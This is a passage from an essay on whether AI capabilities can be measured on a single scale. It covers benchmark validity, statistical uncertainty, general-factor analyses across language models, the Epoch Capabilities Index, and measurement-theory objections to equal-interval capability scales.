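| Define what is to be measured | Well, but it mixes reading comprehension with logic |
| Measure nothing else | Arithmetic slips can cost marks |
| Choose representative questions | Writers worked from varied prompts, but there are no reworded versions |
| Admit the limits of reused material | Its makers wrote all the questions from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret questions, and no marker to help developers keep it out of training data |
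| Use statistics | Repeated runs, with the spread of results |
| Analyse the errors | Not done, though other researchers did so later |
| Justify the test's validity | Little on how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths. Problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made the same complaint about earlier benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comparing them to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

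A benchmark's label can be checked against data. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and a test of something else should rank them differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. One benchmark of social bias agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In that benchmark, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

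A benchmark's scoring method was also a better predictor of which other benchmarks it agreed with than the ability it was supposed to measure. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers formed their own group, whatever their subject.

This means that a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is not, by itself, evidence of reasoning as opposed to knowledge. It does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Height and vocabulary are correlated across children of different ages because both grow with age, and training a larger model on more data may similarly improve both its knowledge and its reasoning.

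### Predicting performance elsewhere

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on something else. It can be high even when construct validity is low. The school's Latin puzzles are a bad test of reasoning, but they might predict quite well who will pass a Latin exam. Miotti's argument requires predictive validity above all, since a regulator wants to know what a system will do outside the test.

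Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that models' scores on intelligence-style benchmarks have only a limited correlation with their performance elsewhere. They compared scores on two versions of ARC with models' standing on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also looked at three benchmarks of practical tasks: answering questions, extracting information from text and solving programming problems. Models that did better on ARC did not always do better on these other measures.

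The evidence for this is thin. It consists of two graphs, and the paper's main text gives no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot tell whether "limited" means 0.1 or 0.7. That some models do better on ARC and worse on LMArena shows only that the correlation is imperfect. LMArena is also a questionable standard, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. The three practical tests are benchmarks too, not records of real work. The rankings that Desai and colleagues collected suggest the opposite for capability benchmarks in general, since a model's rank on one was usually a fair guide to its rank on another.

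Dhar and colleagues would drop intelligence and measure generality instead. They define it as a model's expected performance over tasks drawn from some mix Q:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. Dhar and colleagues also want to know how success changes with difficulty, because two models can have the same average while one fails on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. These measures describe performance without making any claim about what produces it. But somebody has to choose Q, the mix of tasks, just as somebody has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Dhar and colleagues show that testing on n independent tasks instead of one shrinks the error in the average by a factor of about √n, but only if future tasks come from the same mix, which a regulator worried about a new kind of misuse cannot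 assume.

### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he describes them as fundamentally broken but fixable, and asks why they have driven so much progress anyway. Part of his answer is that they rank models well, even though the scores themselves mean little.

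The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, a loss equal to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in much the same order. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a further test on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

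So rankings transfer better than scores, at least for image classifiers. But *Does progress on ImageNet transfer* (2023) found that ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well on other images from the web and less well on many real-world image collections from other sources.

Language models face a more serious problem. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, points out that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. The ImageNet models had, but each language model developer collects its own training data. If one pupil has practised on past papers and another has not, their order in the exam may not hold in the next subject.

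Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough for ControlAI's purposes. A regulator could learn from it that next year's model is ahead of this year's, but not how far ahead, or whether it has crossed a limit.

### How much of a score is luck

Even a valid test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. A model that gets 70% on 200 questions might have got 66% or 75% on another 200 of the same kind. Statisticians estimate the size of this effect with the standard error:

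√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors (about 6 points in this case) of the model's true rate. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 64% to 76%.

Suppose a second model gets 74% on a different 200 questions. The errors in the two scores combine, so the 4-point difference has an interval of almost 9 points either way, from about −5 to +13, and the second model could be the worse one. For the interval around a 4-point difference to exclude zero, each model would need to answer about 970 questions.

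If both models answer the same 200 questions, the tester can do better by looking only at the questions where they disagree. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, does not help to separate them. Here are two ways that scores of 70% and 74% could arise:

| | Rarely disagree | Often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 138 | 124 |
| Only the second model right | 10 | 24 |
| Only the first model right | 2 | 16 |
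| Both wrong | 50 | 36 |
| Interval for the 4-point difference | about +1 to +7 | about −2 to +10 |

In the left-hand column, the second model wins 10 of the 12 disagreements. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time, which is fair evidence that the second is better. In the right-hand column, it wins 24 of 40, which could easily be luck. Pairing helps because it removes the luck of drawing easy or hard questions, and it helps most when the models find the same questions hard. Beger and colleagues used this kind of paired test to confirm that o3 found the intended rule more often than it drew the right grid.

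The correct interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If only the 200 questions matter, choosing them adds no uncertainty, so all of it comes from the model giving different answers on different runs. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. When companies announce that one model has beaten another by two points, they seldom specify which kind of accuracy they mean.

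Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required extra assumptions. It also revealed differences that averages don't show. A set of models scored about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether arguments were valid. On the tables, a model tended to get the same result each time it tried a question, but some questions were much harder than others. The argument questions were more similar in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently. To get a more precise measurement, a tester should therefore add questions about tables, while repeating the same questions would help more for arguments.

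In January 2026, NIST also asked for comments on broader guidance, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

These calculations can't correct for a badly chosen set of questions. An interval for generalised accuracy assumes that the questions are like a random sample from a wider population of questions, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling at all. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with. A thousand more AIME questions would make the interval much narrower, but the score still wouldn't predict how well a model does with large numbers.

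## One general ability or several

Even with valid and reliable tests, researchers could put AI systems on a single scale of general reasoning only if one number could summarize each system's results on many different tests. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether one number can do this for people.

### From correlated scores to a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the correlation between two tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single hidden ability, general intelligence or g, contributes to every score.

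Factor analysis is a method for working back from correlations to hidden abilities. In its simplest form, each score is a mixture of g and something peculiar to the test:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

Here λᵢ is the test's "loading", which is its correlation with g. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

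The analyst sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. Here the square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loading is also the share of the test's variance (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) that g accounts for. This share averages about 65% across the three tests. In studies of people, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

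A single factor can fit almost any positive correlations among three tests, so a good fit is little evidence for a general ability (g). With four tests, the one-factor theory can fail, because it requires that r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. If tests 3 and 4 also both depend on vocabulary, they will correlate more strongly than g predicts, and the analyst will need a second factor.

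### Correlation without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any general ability. He assumed that the mind has many small abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, and people who are strong in one are no more likely to be strong in another. If each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find.

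Factor analysis can't distinguish the two theories. If one test draws on a fraction p of the abilities and another on a fraction q, the expected correlation between them is √p × √q. As in Spearman's theory, this is a product of one number for each test. A test that draws on 81 of the 100 abilities will appear to have a loading of 0.9 on a general ability that doesn't exist.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes between g as a summary of the correlations between scores on different mental tests, which is well established, and g as something in the mind that causes those correlations, which is disputed. The correlations could also arise because separate abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths textbook.

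The distinction affects what a regulator can infer about an untested task. If one ability causes all the scores, a model with high scores should do well on any new task that needs reasoning. If Thomson's theory applies to AI, the model's performance depends on whether it has the small abilities that the new task requires.

### How many factors researchers find in language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.56. The researchers found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small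 samples also produced three factors.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than in people. This may be partly because the tests were unusually reliable, since many had hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability.

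Gignac and Szodorai had already distinguished intelligence from achievement, and the new study did not establish which of them the general factor represents. The factor would appear either way. For example, pupils who revise harder than their classmates for every exam will tend to do better in every exam, whatever their ability to solve new problems.

A third analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left. The first of these components captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark. The second was only just larger than random data would produce. Models with high values on the second component were good at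 operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

These results conflict less than their different numbers of factors suggest. Burnell and colleagues' factors were themselves correlated (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning), so a general factor could underlie them. Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor did not fit the data by itself, so they had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

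The tests also differed. Burnell and colleagues included four tests that directly measured how well a model predicts text or judges grammar, and these defined the language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor. Similarly, Claudiness could appear only because Epoch AI included benchmarks for operating computers.

The choice of models matters just as much. Here are some invented scores for three old models (A to C) and three new ones (D to F):

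| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| E | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| F | 80 | 85 | 70 |

Across all six models, algebra and history correlate at 0.95, and the first principal component captures about 98% of the variance in the table. Among the new models alone, algebra and history correlate at −1, because each gain in one comes with a loss in the other. An analyst who dropped history would again find a perfect general factor, because algebra and geometry always rise together.

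Real data show the same effect. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tried to avoid this by analysing each period separately on four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the drop could easily be chance, though the general factor may have weakened as developers specialised.

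Large samples have a different weakness, because many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals. A sample of 591 models therefore doesn't contain 591 independent cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, but models with quite different names may still share an ancestor.

### Is the general factor just size?

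Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor might reflect little more than size. Kearns (2026) makes this argument against Ilić and Gignac in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A standard factor analysis of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from one benchmark produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Size, meaning the number of adjustable numbers in the network, explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then included size in the analysis and stretched out the scores near 0% and 100%, where percentages bunch together. The new analysis produced three factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, instead of one dominant factor.

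Kearns credits this change to including size, but also reports an analysis that stretched the scores and left size out. The factors' shares were almost identical in that analysis, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the stretching seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explains less than half of the differences on the original factor. Even if it explained all of them, the factor could still be real, because larger networks might have more of a general ability. Measuring the factor would be less useful in that case, since a developer can find out a model's size without testing it.

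Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a strong general factor in the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. Larger models reliably scored higher on this factor, but it did not fully explain the answers. The best simple description added a separate factor for each benchmark, and some pairs of questions were still more closely related than that description could explain.

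Some of the separate abilities may work against each other. In Hardy and colleagues' data, when training improved models' ability to follow instructions, their scores on a benchmark of reasoning about stories tended to fall. Burnell and colleagues had noticed that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

### Building one index from many benchmarks

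Averaging scores is a bad way to compare models that took different tests, because 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts. Its basic model gives the chance of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

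Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability exceeds difficulty by 3, it is about 95%. The analyst estimates both by finding the values that best fit everyone's answers. Students who sat different exams can be compared if the exams are linked, for instance by other students who sat both.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

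expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the idea that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, unless a benchmark is so hard that the model gets 0% or so easy that it gets 100%. The formula uses an S-shaped curve, so scores level off gradually near 0% and 100%.

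Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a new model scores 60% on WeirdML and 80% on ARC-AGI. Turning the formula round gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

- From WeirdML, C = 145.4 + 0.405 / 0.08 ≈ 150.5.
- From ARC-AGI, C = 145.4 + 1.386 / 0.21 = 152.0.

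No single value of C produces both scores exactly. The value with the smallest total squared error is about 151.6, which predicts 62% and 79%. It lies closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because that benchmark is steeper, so a small change in C changes the expected score more. We can use this value to predict the model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken. With a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, for example, the expected score is σ(0.1 × (151.6 − 160)), or about 30%.

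The real calculation estimates every C, D and a together, and attaches a range of plausible values to each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Whether a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale is a further question.)

The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Among models released by early August 2026, Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the highest value:

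| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

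The index clearly separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, but the intervals for the top four models overlap almost completely. Easier benchmarks no longer help separate them. On ARC-AGI, for example, the formula gives expected scores of 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97% for Claude Fable 5.

The formula has only one C for each model, so the index would produce a single ranking even if the models had several unrelated abilities. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6, slightly below the 96.0 of LLaMA-7B, an older general model about a fifth of its size. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity to show such differences. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well at maths as a typical model with 160 overall.

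### Arbitrary weights and strange errors

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such index could be the correct measure of general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across a broad range of environments. But there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to sort them into types or weight the types. For any formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

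In the invented table, the weight given to each subject can change which model comes first. If the three subjects count equally, model F comes first, with an average of 78.3 against 75 for D. If history counts three times as much as each of the others, D comes first, with 77 against 75 for F. But no choice of positive weights can put an old model above a new one, because every new model beats every old one in all three subjects.

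Arbitrary weights therefore do little harm when one system is far ahead of another, but a lot when two are close. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Enforcing a cap on general intelligence would require distinguishing between leading models, whose ranking depends most on the choice of method.

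Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that a strange error does not refute high ability. An image-recognition program can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for people to see. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program has no real understanding. But people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. AI systems work differently from human brains, so we should expect them to fail in different places.

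The argument about errors is sound, but it is weaker evidence against a single scale than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suppose. They think that if intelligence were a single quantity, one egregious mistake would show that a system was far below the human level. Item response theory doesn't imply this, because a test-taker whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 3 still gets it wrong about 5% of the time. However, a single scale can't explain why a system would repeatedly fail one kind of easy task while succeeding at harder tasks of other kinds.

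The main reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a number can help with prediction even if its definition is partly arbitrary. A consumer price index depends on which goods someone chose to include, but it still gives a fair idea of whether next month's shopping will cost more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. In AI, the correlations are fairly strong. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between those in the same category. But a correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for only about 46% of the variation in ranks on the other.

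### Evidence that could decide

Hardy and colleagues tested how useful a single number is by predicting answers that were left out of its calculation. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. A single general factor predicted well, scoring 0.90, but adding a factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six separate factors with no general one also scored 0.95, so good prediction doesn't prove that a general ability exists.

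Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though such training could improve performance on other tasks too.

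Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. A strong correlation among models of the same generation and similar size would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for them. A developer could test the question more directly by giving one of two identical copies of a model extra training in a single skill, such as programming, and comparing the copies on unrelated tasks. Broad gains would be evidence of a shared ability. If only programming improved, that would suggest developers have to build each ability separately.

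## Units, equal intervals and common standards

Even if one ability lies behind most benchmark scores, Miotti's second premise is that researchers can put it on a scale, which takes more than ranking models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 4 points above GPT-4. The later improvement was about five times as large only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the index.

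### What each kind of scale can answer

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far someone can change the numbers without changing what they mean. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this classification to AI. Apart from nominal scales, which only label things (types of network, for example), there are three kinds:

| Scale | Harmless changes | Example in AI | Question it can answer |
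|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Rank on a leaderboard | Is this model ahead of last year's? |
| Interval | Moving the zero, resizing the unit | A score from item response theory, if its assumptions hold | Is progress speeding up? |
| Ratio | Resizing the unit | Training time, energy use | Has the quantity doubled? |

Suppose a company's models score 10, 20 and 40 in successive years. On an interval scale, progress has sped up, because the second gain is twice the first. If the scale is only ordinal, the scores could be replaced with 10, 20 and 25, which keep the same order but make progress appear to slow down.

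Celsius is an interval scale. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, and each is a rise of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

Miotti's safety factor needs a ratio scale, and Anthropic's policy already needs an interval scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress if AI's own contribution makes capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate ever sustained without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and cites gains on the Epoch index. "Twice as fast" compares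 one gain with another, so it is meaningful only if a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

### How temperature got its scale

Early instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Makers then marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. This assumed that the liquid in the tube expands evenly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that mercury and alcohol thermometers give systematically different scales. Nobody could tell which liquid expanded more evenly just by watching them, because that would have required a correct thermometer.

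Theory eventually provided a way out. In the middle of the nineteenth century, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined temperature by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ from something hot and gives off heat Q₂ to something cold:

Q₁ / Q₂ = T₁ / T₂

The ratio is the same whatever substance the engine contains. If the hot side is at 400 kelvin and the cold side at 300, the engine gives off at least three quarters of the heat and turns at most one quarter into work. Kelvin's scale has a true zero, so 400 kelvin is twice the temperature of 200 kelvin.

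Intelligence has no equivalent of the heat engine yet. Lewis's best candidate is effective compute, the amount of computing that older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model's performance. It is a ratio scale, but it measures an input, so ten times the effective compute doesn't imply ten times the capability, or any other specific multiple. Lewis also thinks that thermometry had an easier start. The liquids in thermometers all expanded nearly linearly, whereas one measure of AI progress rises linearly and another exponentially. Thermometer makers also had freezing and boiling points to check against, and AI has few equivalents.

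One reader of the post objected that even Kelvin's scale isn't obviously the right one, since someone could insist that the step from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same size as the step from 100 to 1,000. That is true, and it makes the task look a little less hopeless. Physicists could use the logarithm of temperature, but they prefer kelvins because the laws of heat are simpler that way. A scale of intelligence wouldn't have to be uniquely true either, but there would need to be laws that gave a reason to choose it over the alternatives. Under premise 3, the hope is to find those laws after the scale exists. The example of temperature suggests that the scale and the laws have to develop together.

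### Is ability a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic complaint that psychologists assume abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. Length is plainly a quantity, because two rods laid end to end can be as long as a third, but two people's abilities can't be combined this way. Michell argues that abilities might only have an order, like ranks in an army, and that fitting a formula that includes a number for ability cannot show otherwise.

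Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, can test this without joining anything end to end. It needs two factors that jointly produce an outcome, as ability and difficulty produce a chance of success. If both factors are quantities that combine by addition or subtraction, the chances must follow certain patterns. A model with a higher chance of success than another on one item must never have a lower chance on a different item. Trade-offs must also be consistent. Suppose that replacing model A with model B makes up exactly for replacing item 2 with the harder item 3, and that replacing B with C makes up exactly for replacing item 1 with item 2. Then replacing A with C must make up exactly for replacing item 1 with item 3. Data can violate these conditions, so data that met them would be evidence that ability and difficulty are quantities of this kind.

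Supporters of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch think his model answers Michell. It is the simplest form of item response theory, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose that model A's odds of success are three times model B's:

| | Model B | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 75% (odds of 3 to 1) | 90% (9 to 1) |
| Hard item | 10% (1 to 9) | 25% (1 to 3) |

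The gap in percentage points differs, but the odds triple both times, and they would triple on any other item. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which items the tester chose. Equal steps in ability multiply the odds by the same factor, which gives the scale its equal intervals.

The model works only if every item responds equally sharply to ability, a single ability explains the results, guessing doesn't help, and success on one item doesn't affect success on another. AI benchmarks fail the first condition badly. Under Epoch AI's estimated slopes, a 10-point gain on its index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Hardy and colleagues found separate benchmark factors, which is evidence against a single ability. A tester could throw out the items that don't fit, but, as Lewis says, a good fit would then prove little, because the tester chose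 the items to fit the model.

Michell has also raised a puzzle about equal intervals. Suppose a test were improved until every item had a sharp threshold, so that all models above a certain ability passed it and all models below failed. The results of this seemingly perfect test would contain only an order, since a model that passed ten items would be ahead of one that passed nine by some unknown amount. The equal intervals came from the models' inconsistency, so they disappear when it does. Lewis suggests, as a possible answer, that a sharp item is less informative than a gradual one, because a pass or fail gives a tester less information than a probability. But this works only if the inconsistency comes from the ability and not from noise in the test. The puzzle still seems open to me.

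### The case against a good y-axis

Lewis argues that people who say AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" are describing the shape of a line on a chart, which depends on the vertical axis. Their claims require that axis to be an interval scale of capability, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists.

The argument starts from two links, one between a test score and the skill the test measures, such as answering maths questions, and one between that skill and what people care about, such as mathematical ability. Scores can rank people even when these links are loose. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But nobody would call the first pupil 50% better, because scores can measure how much better someone is only when both links are nearly as exact as scientific laws. Sprinting is a rare case where they are, since a runner who takes twice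 as long over 100 metres is about half as fast.

Lewis then goes through the available measures and finds a loose link in each:

- Benchmark scores stop at 0% and 100%, and a point may matter more in one place than another. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts.
- Elo ratings, which come from chess, do measure the odds of winning on a proper scale. But chess engines beat people almost every time partly because they never blunder, and odds of a million to one wouldn't make an engine a million times better at chess.
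- Error in predicting text is a real quantity too, but it resembles reaction time in people, which is only loosely related to intelligence.
- The Epoch index gets its intervals from the curve that its makers assumed.
- METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human work, and its exponential rise may come from the way people slow down on hard tasks.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 88% and 99% on the same benchmark. To turn these scores into abilities, an analyst has to assume a curve. The logistic curve converts a score p into ln(p / (1 − p)). The normal curve converts it into the number of standard deviations above average that would put a test-taker ahead of a share p of the population. The analyst could also use the raw score.

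| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 99% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.31 |
| Normal | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Straight line | 38 | 11 | 0.29 |

With the same data, progress speeds up on the logistic curve, slows very slightly on the normal curve, and slows sharply on the straight line.

Enough data could sometimes show which curve to use. Chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide much less evidence about which curve is right. Lewis notes that when Epoch AI's researchers compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two fitted almost equally well, explaining about 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

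Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, and worries more that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark makers aim for questions that separate the current leaders. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers trained newer models to do. If the tests shifted towards the models' strengths, the shift could have caused some of the acceleration that the index shows in 2024. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the formula may have allowed for the steeper slopes correctly.

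Readers offered few direct rebuttals, and one said that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees. Another replied that the Epoch index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is exponential growth on the other. Lewis accepts this. It removes the apparent conflict between the two charts but doesn't show which, if either, has equal intervals.

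A stronger reply is that many predictions don't need equal intervals. If someone stretched the top half of the Epoch index, moved every model and benchmark there to match, and adjusted the curve accordingly, each model's expected score on each benchmark would stay exactly the same. Lewis's objection therefore doesn't matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a particular model will pass a particular test, but it does matter to someone who extends a straight trend line to next year's model, because stretching the scale bends the line.

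Lewis also concedes that people can compare some gaps without a proper scale. The difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is obviously larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was surely larger than the gap between any two models at the top of Epoch AI's table. For finer questions, Lewis recommends dropping general capability and looking at concrete evidence, such as security incidents, insurance premiums, revenue and unemployment.

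### Hours of human work as a unit

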